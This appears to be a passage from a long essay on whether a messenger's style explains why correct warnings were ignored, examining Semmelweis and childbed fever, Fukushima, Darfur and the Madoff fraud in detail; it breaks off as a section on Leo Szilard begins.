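# When risk warnings fail because of the messenger's style, from Semmelweis to AI safety

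## How a messenger's style could sink a correct warning

After a disaster, inquiries often find that somebody saw it coming and told the people in charge. Why they did nothing is disputed, and one popular answer blames the messenger, meaning the person or body that delivered the warning. On this view, the warning was sound and would have worked if the messenger had not been rude, talked like a prophet, or lacked the right post. The usual first example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in 1840s Vienna whose colleagues rejected his advice to disinfect their hands before attending births. People now offer the same explanation for the hostile reception of some warnings about artificial intelligence (AI).

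A Cassandra is someone who correctly warned of disaster and was not believed. The name comes from a Trojan princess in Greek myth who could see the future but was cursed never to be believed. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism policy in the White House before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and R. P. Eddy studied modern cases in their book *Warnings* (2017). In a talk for Big Think, Clarke said that all the Cassandras they knew of had been criticised in similar terms, such as "obstreperous" and "obsessive". Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, said at an event with Clarke, covered by MIT News in *Why we should welcome warnings*, that many of these people have "a special talent for burning bridges". Clarke is hardly a neutral witness, since he had himself warned of al-Qaeda before 2001 and officials had complained of his manner.

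### Three traits that come apart

*Style* here covers three traits, which need not occur together. An abrasive messenger insults, scolds or is combative towards the audience. A prophetic messenger speaks of catastrophe as nearly certain and presents themselves as seeing what others cannot. An outsider lacks the job, degree or field that the audience expects of an authority.

Clarke was an insider, a career civil servant who chaired the government's counter-terrorism group. *National Policy Coordination* (2004), by the 9/11 Commission's staff, reported that some colleagues found his working style abrasive and that several wanted the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, to fire him. Berger kept him on and told the Commission's staff, "I wanted a pile driver."

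The case of the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi is close to the reverse. In 1997 he published an article in a science journal describing how a large earthquake could cut outside power to Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant while a tsunami swamped its backup generators, leading to a meltdown. The local prefecture asked industry experts about it. Haruki Madarame, then a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, dismissed Ishibashi because of his field, replying by letter that he was "a nobody" in nuclear engineering, according to a 2011 *Bloomberg* story on the blog EX-SKF. Ishibashi repeated his warning before a parliamentary budget committee in February 2005, as The Japan Times recalled in *Signs of disaster were there to see* (2011).

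Cassandra is the model for prophetic self-presentation. The classicist Emily Wilson said on Hidden Brain's *The Cassandra Curse* that Cassandra speaks in symbols. She foresees an ox at the altar and blood, but never says outright that Clytemnestra is waiting indoors with an axe. People of high rank can draw a milder version of the same complaint. Mukesh Kapila ran the United Nations' operations in Sudan in 2003 and 2004, and came to believe that the government was committing genocide in Darfur. He took this to the Sudanese authorities, then to ambassadors, then to foreign ministries. In Frontline's 2007 interview *Mukesh Kapila*, he said that senior people in the UN's own political department had accused him of being "unstable and hysterical".

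### Why listeners look at the source

Style matters mainly because audiences usually cannot check a warning for themselves. Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, tried for years to persuade the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. He brought formulas and charts. "He was talking to lawyers", Clarke said in the Big Think talk. "They didn't get it." Listeners who cannot follow the evidence tend to judge who is speaking, how they speak, and whether anyone else agrees. Clarke told the MIT audience that the first thing a decision maker asks is "Who else believes you?"

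Psychologists use the term source credibility for a listener's estimate of whether a messenger is in a position to know the truth and would report it honestly. Attacks on messengers tend to target either their knowledge or their honesty. Madarame attacked Ishibashi's knowledge. Some officials questioned Kapila's judgement, while others suspected a publicity stunt to raise money for aid. When Clarke publicly criticised the Bush administration's record on terrorism in March 2004, the White House and its allies attacked his motives, portraying him as a disgruntled job seeker with books to sell (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Style also affects credibility, because a scolding tone can look like a grudge and great certainty can look like poor judgement.

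Discounting a warning means giving it less weight because of who delivers it or how, and it can be reasonable. Suppose an official puts the chance of some disaster at 1 in 100. One messenger raises the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and in 4 per cent of cases where it is not. After a warning from this messenger, the official should raise the estimate to about 17 in 100. A second messenger also catches 80 per cent of real dangers but raises the alarm in 40 per cent of cases where there is no danger. An identically worded warning from this messenger should raise the estimate only to about 2 in 100.

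Officials rarely know those rates, so they guess them from style. That makes sense only if abrasive, prophetic or outsider messengers do raise more false alarms than other people. The record of failed prophecies is evidence on whether they do, and laboratory work on credibility is evidence on how listeners behave. Even where the guess is fair on average, it is a poor substitute for checking the evidence for the warning when someone could.

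Judging by source can also protect the wrong party. *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*, by the law firm Cooley, notes that Madoff's high reputation as a broker-dealer may be one reason an inexperienced SEC team did not look into his operations. A better checklist for sources may not help either. Clarke and Eddy's "Cassandra Coefficient" scores the messenger, the decision makers, the issue and the critics, but the blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) found that it would have given the Madoff warnings somewhat low priority.

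### Style against its rivals

The claim that a messenger's style sank a warning implies that the same people would have acted if a courteous insider had given them the same warning, with the same evidence, at the same time. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the messenger was rude and the audience did nothing.

Kapila's case shows how the stronger claim can fail. The governments he visited already knew about Darfur, so a calmer warning would have told them nothing new. Ambassadors in Khartoum had better intelligence than the UN, and officials in some capitals showed him photographs. Nearly everywhere, officials told him to wait because a peace agreement between Sudan's north and south was close and they did not want to jeopardize it.

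Apart from the messenger's style, a correct warning may have failed because the evidence was weak at the time, the warning contradicted accepted theory, acting on it would have burdened or shamed the audience, or the audience had the power to ignore it. All four explanations apply to some degree in the Japanese nuclear case.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, much as Ishibashi had described for Hamaoka. People still dispute whether the evidence beforehand was good enough. A 2002 government assessment had pointed to a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, and a district court later ordered former executives of the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to pay 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in 2025 (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation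 ruling*). The presiding judge held that the assessment gave TEPCO insufficient grounds for rushing to build defences and that the tsunami was "not foreseeable" (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International). The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a policy research institute, had reached nearly the opposite view. It concluded that the accident was preventable and that TEPCO and its regulator had paid too little attention to evidence that huge tsunamis struck the region about once every thousand years. The court was judging legal duty and Carnegie was judging engineering practice, so a reader can accept much of both.

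The warners also contradicted accepted theory. Yukinobu Okamura, the head of an earthquake research centre, raised the tsunami danger at an official meeting in June 2009. A TEPCO executive rebuffed him because the company and the government thought earthquakes were the greater threat, according to an account carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

People stood to lose money, face and power by listening. After Fukushima, Hamaoka's owner estimated that a seawall there would take 18 months and cost 100 billion yen. The shame shows in one of Ishibashi's recollections. In 1994 he published a book suggesting that Japan's building codes put its cities at risk, and his boss marched him to the Construction Ministry to apologise. Five months later the Kobe earthquake killed more than 5,500 people. As for power, Madarame rose to head Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, and Hamaoka's reactors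 kept running until the prime minister pleaded on television for their closure, two months after Fukushima.

In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke named ideology, existing agendas, the size of the problem and its lack of precedent among the stronger reasons why experts go unheard, ahead of their manner. In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, the political scientists Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) identified six main factors in whether warnings of foreign wars are heeded. One is the credibility and abilities of officials who warn from inside government. Others are how hard the case was to diagnose, how much else competed for attention, and what policy the audience already favoured.

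These explanations can also combine with style. An official who refuses to act because of the cost may prefer to say that the messenger is a crank. Style is then an excuse for the refusal and not a cause of it. Historical documents will still be full of complaints about style, so the complaints alone are weak evidence that style made a warning fail.

### Timing and pairs

The timing test is whether the offending style came before or after the rejection. Clarke describes a feedback loop in which messengers who meet with silence, ridicule or dismissal become more strident, and their stridency then puts people off. If a messenger became strident only after the first rejection, stridency cannot have caused that rejection, though it may have contributed to later ones.

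Kapila spent months in private diplomacy and spoke to the world's media only after it failed. By his account, going public worked better. The UN Security Council issued a statement on Darfur within weeks and passed a resolution within three months, though he thought it came too late to matter much. Clarke's case is more mixed. The attacks on his motives in 2004 came too late to affect what officials decided before September 2001, but the complaints about his abrasiveness concern those earlier years, so timing alone does not rule out his manner as a cause. There is some evidence that his manner was not to blame. Notes of a June 1999 meeting record that senior officials rejected strikes on al-Qaeda's camps partly because the strikes would achieve little and might backfire, which are objections to the proposal itself.

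A messenger's style must come before the rejection to have caused it, but that order is far from enough to show that it did. The timing test also can't assess the effect of outsider standing, because that always precedes the rejection. Ishibashi, for example, was a seismologist before he wrote about reactors. The test also depends on dated evidence of how someone behaved early on, when few people had reason to record it.

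The paired-messenger test compares the reception of nearly the same warning from messengers with different styles. If a respected, well-mannered insider failed as badly as the scold, style was probably not decisive. Madoff's fraud is an unusually good test case because the SEC's inspector general reviewed every complaint. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive ones between 1992 and 2008. They included a detailed analysis that reached the SEC in three versions, the last titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", along with a complaint from a respected hedge fund manager, a tip from an anonymous informant and a letter from a "concerned citizen". Another consisted of internal e-mails, found by SEC examiners, from a firm whose own staff doubted Madoff's trades.

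The SEC did open examinations and investigations, but in all of them it failed to check Madoff's trading with an independent third party, the one step that would have exposed him. Kotz described inexperienced teams that looked for the wrong offence and accepted implausible answers. Power may have played a part. The Washington Times (2009) quoted the charge of "a culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite", but Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered. One messenger's difficult style cannot explain all these failures, because polite and anonymous sources fared no better.

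Fukushima is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. TEPCO dismissed Okamura, whom *Atomic warnings ignored* (Deutsche Welle, 2011) called Japan's leading earthquake researcher. It also neglected a 2007 study by its own senior safety engineer, which put the chance that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences within 50 years at roughly 10 per cent. Outsider status cannot explain why TEPCO neglected its own engineer's study. But Ishibashi's warning was different, since he wrote about another plant and gave no such probability.

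Pairs of messengers with different outcomes are harder to interpret. Kapila's counterpart over Darfur was Andrew Natsios, the head of the US government's aid agency, whose warnings the Bush administration took up. Natsios calls himself an "aggressive person", so a forceful manner did not stop him from being heard. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) concludes that a messenger's capacity and credibility are necessary but not always sufficient. On Hidden Brain, Christoph Meyer attributed Natsios's success to his projections of the death toll, a conservative pedigree that made him seem "part of us", and the way he tied the crisis to the president's Christian supporters. The programme's host, Shankar Vedantam, added that Natsios asked for no great change of policy. Satellite photographs of burning villages also supported his case. Any of these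 could explain why the two men's warnings were received differently. The audience may also have mattered, because Kapila testified that Washington was the one capital that did not tell him to keep quiet.

### The cases nobody remembers

Clarke and Eddy's past cases are all warnings that came true and that people in charge ignored. Remembering such warners and forgetting those who were wrong creates selection bias. Testing whether a messenger's style makes warnings fail also requires cases of abrasive messengers whom audiences heeded and polite ones whom they ignored. To estimate how likely a rejected messenger is to be right, we would need to include the rejected messengers who were wrong. Semmelweis is famous because he was right, so his fame doesn't help us estimate the odds that another doctor disliked by his colleagues is right.

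Hindsight also leads people to count warnings that were never given. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda is often cited as a case where many warnings were ignored. For *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), Meyer and colleagues went back to the sources and found that most of the warnings other writers cite contained no warning. In foreign-policy reporting generally, they found warnings so hedged or so deeply buried in routine text that readers could miss them. This is also a failure of delivery, but the opposite of the one in the popular story, where the messenger is too blunt. A CIA review of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) drew a similar lesson, that analysts should express warnings directly and clearly.

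Some people who see a danger never warn anyone. *Crying wolf* (2024), a working paper by Joshua Lewis of New York University and others, reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large dangers because they expected others to blame them as alarmists if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one to speak. If that holds outside the studies, those who do speak up alone will tend to be unusually sure of themselves or unusually unconcerned about what others think of them, whether or not they are right. Abrasive and prophetic people would then be common among famous warners even if their style had never stopped anyone from listening to them.

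## Semmelweis and childbed fever, 1843 to 1865

Childbed fever, or puerperal fever, killed women within days of giving birth. Nobody in the 1840s knew it was a bacterial infection. Most European doctors blamed miasma (bad air) or causes such as fright and offended modesty. Ignaz Semmelweis, from Buda in Hungary, saw the disease firsthand in 1846, when he became assistant to Johann Klein, the professor of obstetrics at Vienna's General Hospital.

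Semmelweis was right about how childbed fever spread in his hospital, his superior pushed him out, and he called other doctors murderers. Whether the insults explain the rejection depends first on the order of these events.

### Two clinics and a colleague's death

The hospital trained medical students in its first maternity clinic and student midwives in its second. Admissions alternated by day, except that the first clinic took everyone from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon, so the two clinics had similar patients. From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 women died out of 20,042 admissions to the first clinic, or 9.9 per cent, compared with 691 out of 17,791 in the second, or 3.9 per cent. Richard Horton gives these counts in a 2004 review for The New York Review of Books. Women in Vienna knew about the gap and begged to be admitted to the midwives' clinic.

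Semmelweis found that most of the usual explanations could not account for a difference in deaths between two clinics in one hospital. The weather was the same for both, and the second clinic, which had fewer deaths, was more crowded. He had women in the first clinic give birth on their sides, as the midwives' patients did. He also persuaded the priest who gave the last rites to stop ringing a bell on his way through the wards, in case the sound was frightening patients to death. Neither change made any difference (Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, 2025, *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*). The authorities had earlier swapped the two clinics' wards, and the deaths had moved with the first clinic.

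In March 1847 Semmelweis's friend Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, died of an infection after a student's knife cut his finger during an autopsy. In *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis* (2019), the retired physician Nicholas Kadar divides Semmelweis's reasoning about the death into two inferences. The first was that Kolletschka had died of the same disease as women with childbed fever, because the findings at his autopsy matched theirs. The second was that the same disease must have the same cause. This was the bolder inference, because nearly every doctor then believed that a single disease could have many causes. The knife had put matter from a corpse into Kolletschka's blood. Doctors and students in the first clinic came to their patients from the dissecting room, while midwives did no autopsies, so Semmelweis concluded that the first clinic's staff must have been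 carrying the same matter on their hands.

Semmelweis chose a chlorine solution because it removed the smell of the corpse from the hands, which soap did not. In the second half of May 1847 he began requiring staff to wash in it before entering the first clinic's labour ward. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician visiting from Strasbourg, recorded that they also had to scrub their fingernails with a brush.

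### The figures and how a friend presented them

The death rate in the first clinic fell to about 2 per cent or lower and stayed there for three months. Then, in October, a woman with an infected cancer of the womb took the bed where the doctors began their rounds. The doctors were then using chlorine only when they entered, and washing with soap and water between patients. Eleven of the twelve women they examined after her developed childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that pus from a living person could cause the fever, as matter from a corpse did, and he ordered a chlorine wash before every examination. In November a patient with an infected knee set off another outbreak. He decided that her discharge had fouled the air of the room and that such patients should be isolated.

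Because of these outbreaks, the death rate for the last seven months of 1847 was 3.04 per cent. In 1848, the first full year of washing, it was 1.27 per cent, compared with more than 7 per cent from 1840 to 1846. Ravel and colleagues give yearly counts for both clinics, which make the effect easier to judge.

| Year | Deaths in the first clinic (medical students) | Deaths in the second clinic (midwives) |
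|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

A general decline in the fever should have lowered deaths in both clinics. Deaths among the midwives' patients did halve between 1846 and 1848, so part of the first clinic's fall may have been luck. But the first clinic's rate dropped by almost nine-tenths, and the gap between the clinics closed. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, call the two-clinic arrangement almost a randomised controlled trial, though nobody in the 1840s thought in those terms.

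Doctors elsewhere first saw much less persuasive evidence. In December 1847 Ferdinand von Hebra, who edited the journal of Vienna's medical society and supported Semmelweis, announced in an editorial that hand disinfection had cut the death rate from 18 per cent to 2.45 per cent. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) shows how he calculated these figures. His "before" figure covered only April and May 1847, when about 17 per cent of mothers died, and left out January to March, when the rate was between 1 and 4 per cent without any chlorine. His "after" figure was an average for June to November, which hid the autumn outbreaks.

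A fairer comparison would have been between 7.8 per cent for January to May and 3.04 per cent for June to December. A table in Semmelweis's book gives 912 births for February 1847, but he must have meant 312, as Lynøe and colleagues work out. The error lowers the January-to-May rate to 5.6 per cent. Lynøe and colleagues think this lower figure helped confirm Klein's doubts, but the table they cite appeared in 1861, so it is unclear whether Klein ever worked from the wrong number.

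Few women died in the winter of 1847 because Semmelweis's predecessor seldom visited the morgue in those months. Semmelweis took over again on 20 March and spent nearly every morning dissecting before he examined the women in labour, and in April 57 of them died. He later wrote that only God knew how many patients had gone early to their graves because of him. To anyone who did not already accept his theory, though, the disease seemed to come and go for no clear reason.

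### Insults that came too late

Semmelweis disliked writing and mostly let others announce his findings. In late 1847 he and his students wrote to leading obstetricians around Europe. In one of these letters, dated 21 December, Heinrich Hermann Schwartz wrote to his chief, Gustav Michaelis, who ran the maternity hospital in Kiel. The letter was very mild. Schwartz wrote that one dared not "with certainty declare propter hoc" (because of the hand washing) and could say only post hoc (after it).

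Hebra published a second editorial in April 1848, comparing the discovery to Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine. Charles Routh, a former student of Semmelweis, reported it to a London medical society that November. Wieger described it in a Strasbourg journal in April 1849, and the physician Joseph Skoda lectured on it to the Academy of Sciences in Vienna in October. Semmelweis himself gave no public account until May 1850 and published nothing on the subject until the late 1850s.

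His book, *The Aetiology, the Concept, and the Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*, came out in 1861. Schreiner's *Ignaz Semmelweis* (2020) dates four open letters to the same year and a last one to 1862. His reputation for abuse comes from these letters. He wrote to Friedrich Scanzoni, the professor of obstetrics in Würzburg, calling him a murderer who deserved to go down in history as "a medical Nero". He wrote that another professor had been "a partner in this massacre". He also said he would save the mothers by removing every professor of obstetrics who believed in epidemics and would not or could not learn his doctrine.

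The important early rejections all came before Semmelweis's abusive writing, so it cannot have caused them. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, published his criticisms in 1848, though Semmelweis did not learn of them until 1858. Klein refused to renew Semmelweis's post in March 1849, and the *Gazette médicale de Paris* dismissed the evidence in 1850.

Semmelweis's style could have done harm later. The Academy of Medicine in Paris opposed his doctrine in 1858, and a congress of German scientists at Speyer did so in 1861, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. Reviewers treated Semmelweis's own book harshly. By then, German professors who had read it had a personal reason to dislike him, and some of them probably let that affect their judgment.

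Dated publications do not show how Semmelweis behaved on the wards, and Klein may have seen a side of him that readers in Copenhagen did not. Little evidence of his manner survives, but it is favorable. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) quotes a fellow student who called him "a jolly companion", and two hospital colleagues who in 1882 remembered "the genial Semmelweis". Friends writing about a dead man decades later may be kind, so this is weak evidence. But his biographer Theodore Obenchain also dates the visible symptoms of his mental illness to between 1857 and 1860, years after he left Vienna.

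Semmelweis's outsider status is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because from the start he was a 29-year-old assistant from Hungary. Provincial birth alone was no great handicap at the hospital, since Skoda and the pathologist Karl Rokitansky, two of the most eminent men on the faculty, were both Bohemians. His junior rank may have mattered more, though both men appealed to Klein in 1849 to keep him on.

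### What the critics objected to

The Paris editorial was a reply to Wieger, who had printed the first clinic's figures for 1840 to 1848. Its writer argued that the doctrine did not follow from the numbers, though he did not call it false. The fall in mortality "could be due to a completely different circumstance", he said, and he reminded readers that epidemics of childbed fever rise and fall unpredictably. According to Kadar and Croft, documents from the Austrian archives show that Klein rejected the evidence for the same reason.

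This was a reasonable objection in 1850. In 1841 alone, the first clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from 0.74 to 22.55 per cent. The authorities had also once halved the number of male students, on the theory that they were rough in their examinations, and deaths had fallen at once but risen again within about three months. The best answer to the objection was the comparison with the midwives' clinic, together with a full year of low death rates. But the table that Kadar and Croft describe covered the first clinic, so the Paris writer may never have seen the midwives' figures.

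Semmelweis responded to the objection with experiments. In 1849 he and Georg Maria Lautner, Rokitansky's assistant, put infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven of them showed the same damage as women who had died of childbed fever. They stopped the work early. The physiologist Ernst Brücke ran a second series in 1850 with ambiguous results. He advised Semmelweis to return to the clinical trial, but Klein had already taken away the post Semmelweis needed for it. Wieger also tried to infect rabbits and failed.

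Levy made the same complaint about statistical fluctuation, and he also thought that the speck of matter a doctor might carry under his fingernails was too small to kill anyone. That was a sensible view for someone without the idea of an organism that multiplies inside the patient. Lynøe and colleagues describe his exchange with Semmelweis, which concerned the evidence, as largely rational.

The deepest disagreement was over Semmelweis's claim that decaying organic matter caused every case of childbed fever. He came to make this true by definition, describing the disease as the fever that results from absorbing such matter. Most doctors defined a disease by its symptoms or autopsy findings and expected it to have several causes. One critic called Semmelweis's solution an "Egg of Columbus", a verbal trick. Allchin, in *The Tragic Hero of Childbed Fever*, recounts that a sympathetic reviewer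 still thought Semmelweis owed his readers proof that no other cause existed. Carter, in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory*, finds that nearly everyone who responded rejected the assumption of a single cause, including men whom historians count as Semmelweis's supporters.

Semmelweis's critics objected to the claim itself, which would have been just as hard to accept from a modest man. Overclaiming of this kind does look a little like presenting oneself as a prophet, since it means speaking with more certainty than the evidence allows.

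Many doctors who rejected the theory still washed their hands. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as Klein's assistant, listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever and put "cadaverous infection" twenty-eighth. He attacked Semmelweis's doctrine throughout his career, but said that he strictly enforced the chlorine washings and forbade students who had touched a corpse to examine women on the same day. Jadraque and Carter checked the clinic's death records for April 1849 to December 1853 and found 66 more deaths than there would have been at the average rate under Semmelweis. A return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,200 more deaths.

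Lynøe and colleagues think that the washing became half-hearted after Semmelweis left, citing 1854, when 9.1 per cent of the first clinic's patients died. Both accounts can be right, because Jadraque and Carter's figures stop in 1853. Semmelweis's own tables put the midwives' clinic at 6.2 per cent in 1854, so carelessness among medical students cannot fully explain that year's deaths. Allchin adds that doctors in England and much of Germany took up handwashing. Much of the profession therefore accepted the precaution but rejected Semmelweis's explanation for it, contrary to the popular story that doctors refused to wash.

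### Blame, Klein and the politics of the faculty

Doctors who accepted the explanation had to admit that they had killed patients. Michaelis in Kiel accepted it, concluded that he had caused many deaths, including his own cousin's, and killed himself in 1848. Few others can have felt this guilt so strongly, but Lynøe and colleagues argue that responsibility for thousands of dead women and babies, and embarrassment at being less safe than midwives, were important reasons doctors resisted the explanation.

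Klein had more to lose than most if Semmelweis was right. For decades before Klein became professor in 1823, students at the Vienna maternity hospital learned on leather models and roughly 1 per cent of mothers died. Teaching with corpses began under him, and over 7 per cent of mothers died that year. Even a gentler assistant with the same theory would have had to tell Klein that his teaching reform had caused the epidemic.

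There was also a power struggle in the medical faculty. Younger professors, including Skoda and Rokitansky, wanted more independence from the old guard, which included Klein. The historian Erna Lesky found in the 1960s that they had used Semmelweis's results against Klein without necessarily agreeing with Semmelweis. Jadraque and Carter note that neither Skoda nor Rokitansky mentioned Semmelweis in lectures or publications after he left, even when the subject was childbed fever. In 1848 Skoda got the faculty to set up a commission to examine the results, and Klein was left off it. Klein protested, and the ministry intervened before the commission could start. The following March Klein declined to extend Semmelweis's appointment, although extensions were normal and the assistants before and after him received one.

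Some accounts also point to the revolution of 1848, which set students and younger staff in Vienna against the Habsburg government. Horton writes that Semmelweis lectured in the plumed hat of the rebels' Academic Legion. The Hungarian scholar István Benedek wrote in 1980 that Semmelweis took no part in the revolution, while Jadraque and Carter say only that his political sympathies are unknown. Klein may still have distrusted him for being Hungarian, but the story about the uniform is poor evidence of that.

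### The historians' quarrel

The case for blaming Semmelweis himself comes mainly from Sherwin Nuland, a surgeon and medical historian at Yale, who made it in a 1979 article, *The Enigma of Semmelweis*, and again in his book *The Doctors' Plague* (2003). Nuland describes a hero with a "self-destroying psyche" who brings about his own fall through "passionate arrogance". He pointed out that Semmelweis had powerful friends and a receptive younger generation, and squandered both. Semmelweis would not publish, deserted his allies, and in 1850 left for Hungary without telling them.

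Nuland's best evidence shows that Semmelweis said too little. This may well have hurt his cause, since it had to rely on other people's partial accounts. People retelling the story tend to confuse this failing with rudeness. Horton objected that Nuland judged Semmelweis, a practising obstetrician with no scientific mentor close to him, by the publishing habits of modern research.

Benedek objected that Nuland had portrayed a confident, active man as an awkward outsider. In a reply published with the objection, Nuland wrote that he had never called Semmelweis an outsider and that "it was his self-concept that did him in". He also conceded that there was no definite evidence that Semmelweis had been active in the revolution. So even the main advocate of the character explanation did not claim that colleagues turned Semmelweis away for being an outsider.

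In a 2019 article, Kadar calls the whole account a myth and "a genre of reality fiction". He argues that Semmelweis's theory was rejected because it conflicted with every existing theory of the disease, and that he lost the Vienna post because of the faculty's fight over academic freedom. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner that philosophers have taken him for, in which case it is unsurprising that people doubted him. Scholl, in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (2013), sees several sound strategies of causal reasoning in the same episode.

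According to Kadar and Croft, Tulodziecki also holds that Semmelweis had lost credibility by twice announcing a single cause before he settled on his final theory. They reply that Semmelweis never published any interim version. They also reject the more common explanation, given by many historians, that Skoda's lecture of October 1849 misled doctors by naming only corpses as the source of infection. Wieger had published an accurate account six months earlier, including the case of a midwife who infected many women with one dirty sponge, and the Paris writer who answered him was still not convinced.

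Lynøe and colleagues blame a different problem of timing. They think Hebra did his friend Semmelweis a disservice by publishing in December 1847, when the results were mediocre and the theory did not yet cover infection from living patients. By their account, the early report drew mostly negative replies, and the much better figures for 1848 stayed unpublished until Semmelweis's 1861 book.

Kadar and Croft contradict both points. They say that Wieger printed the 1848 figures in April 1849, and that neither of Hebra's editorials drew any known response. They have the stronger case on the figures, because they provide a translation of a dated article that contains them. But they seem to overstate the lack of response. Levy's 1848 article was a reply to the first results, which he learned of from either Hebra's journal or one of the letters, and supportive letters also reached Vienna from Kiel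 and Amsterdam.

Their larger claim, that the dominant objection in Europe was to post hoc reasoning, rests on limited evidence: the Paris editorial, Klein's file and indirect signs such as the rabbit experiments. Levy's article adds some support. This is still much more evidence than anyone has produced for the view that doctors in the 1840s rejected the warning because Semmelweis was unpleasant.

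### The "Semmelweis reflex"

Popular writers often blame the audience instead. The "Semmelweis reflex" is people's supposed habit of automatically rejecting new evidence that contradicts their existing beliefs. The origin of the phrase is uncertain. The novelist Robert Anton Wilson used it in *The Game of Life*, a 1979 book by the psychologist Timothy Leary. His definition was a joke about primates on undeveloped planets who punish anyone who discovers an important scientific fact. Later writers use the term seriously. Schreiner describes the reflex as denying new results on principle, and Ravel and colleagues call it a natural inclination.

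The term "Semmelweis reflex" doesn't fit Semmelweis's own case well. Levy, Klein and the Paris writer gave reasons for their objections, some of them good, and Braun kept the washings going while he argued against the theory. Klein was probably also moved by wounded pride and faculty politics, but those are not reflexes either.

Both popular versions leave little room for an argument about evidence, and they tend to omit details that would complicate the story. The online essay *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which follows Nuland, faults Semmelweis for never trying animal experiments, although he did carry them out.

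### Holmes, Lister and the other messengers

Semmelweis was silent at first, so other people delivered his warning. They were mostly courteous, and some were eminent, so their reception is a fair test of whether the messenger's style mattered. Skoda, a celebrated diagnostician, lectured to the Academy of Sciences, but his lecture did not settle the matter. Neither the Paris rebuttal to Wieger's careful article nor a listener's reply to Routh's talk in London concerned anyone's manner. The London listener said that Vienna was the unhealthiest place in Europe, and that the hospital was damp and badly aired and its students dirty.

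In 1843, four years before Semmelweis introduced handwashing in Vienna, the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that doctors themselves were carrying childbed fever from patient to patient. Holmes was a well-connected Boston doctor who became professor of anatomy at Harvard in 1847, and he was a popular writer of some charm. He also claimed less than Semmelweis, allowing that miasma might play a part. Schreiner writes that Holmes met the same enmity as Semmelweis.

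Holmes's best-known opponent was Charles Meigs, a leading obstetrician in Philadelphia. Meigs asked why a contagion would harm women who were pregnant or had just given birth but no one else. Ravel and colleagues present this as an answer to Semmelweis, but Meigs was arguing in the United States, where Holmes was the man to refute. Kolletschka's death would have answered the question, because he was a man who died of the same disease. Writers also credit Meigs with saying that doctors are gentlemen and gentlemen's hands are clean, which suggests that he took Holmes's argument as an insult, however politely Holmes put it.

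Holmes, a polite insider with a more moderate theory, also failed to persuade a leading opponent. This is evidence against Semmelweis's manner or standing being the main obstacle. The comparison is rough, because Holmes faced a different profession in a different country and had case histories, while Semmelweis had the death rates of two large clinics.

The comparison with the British surgeon Joseph Lister seems to favour the style explanation. Lister began treating wounds with phenol, an antiseptic, in August 1865, the day before Semmelweis died in a Vienna asylum after attendants had beaten him. Mangione and Vu (2018), in *Semmelweis at 200*, ask why Lister won respect so quickly when Semmelweis had not. They contrast Lister's humility and charm with Semmelweis's arrogance, and advise innovators to "be bold but be charming". They concede that Louis Pasteur's work on microbes had just appeared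 and may have helped.

Lister's charm probably helped a great deal, but it was not the only difference between him and Semmelweis. Lynøe and colleagues point out that Lister directed attention to the air above the wound, which suited doctors who believed in miasma and did not blame the surgeon's hands. His method also raised the reputation of surgeons, while Semmelweis's had threatened that of obstetricians. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much Lister's charm contributed.

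Lister's evidence was, if anything, weaker than Semmelweis's. He compared patients treated with antiseptic to earlier patients treated without it, 75 people in all, so the objection from Paris that a fall in deaths after a measure need not be due to it applied to him at least as well. The objection did not hold him back for long, because by then his readers knew of Pasteur's work on microbes, which explained why the treatment should work.

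## Leo Szilard and Rachel Carson, 1939 to 1963

The physicist Leo Szilard's case is closer to a natural experiment than the comparison of Semmelweis with Holmes, because Szilard delivered some warnings himself and had better-known people deliver others. In 1939 he warned the US government that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and officials slowly acted on the warning. In 1945 he warned that an American bomb would set off an arms race with the Soviet Union, and officials did not act.

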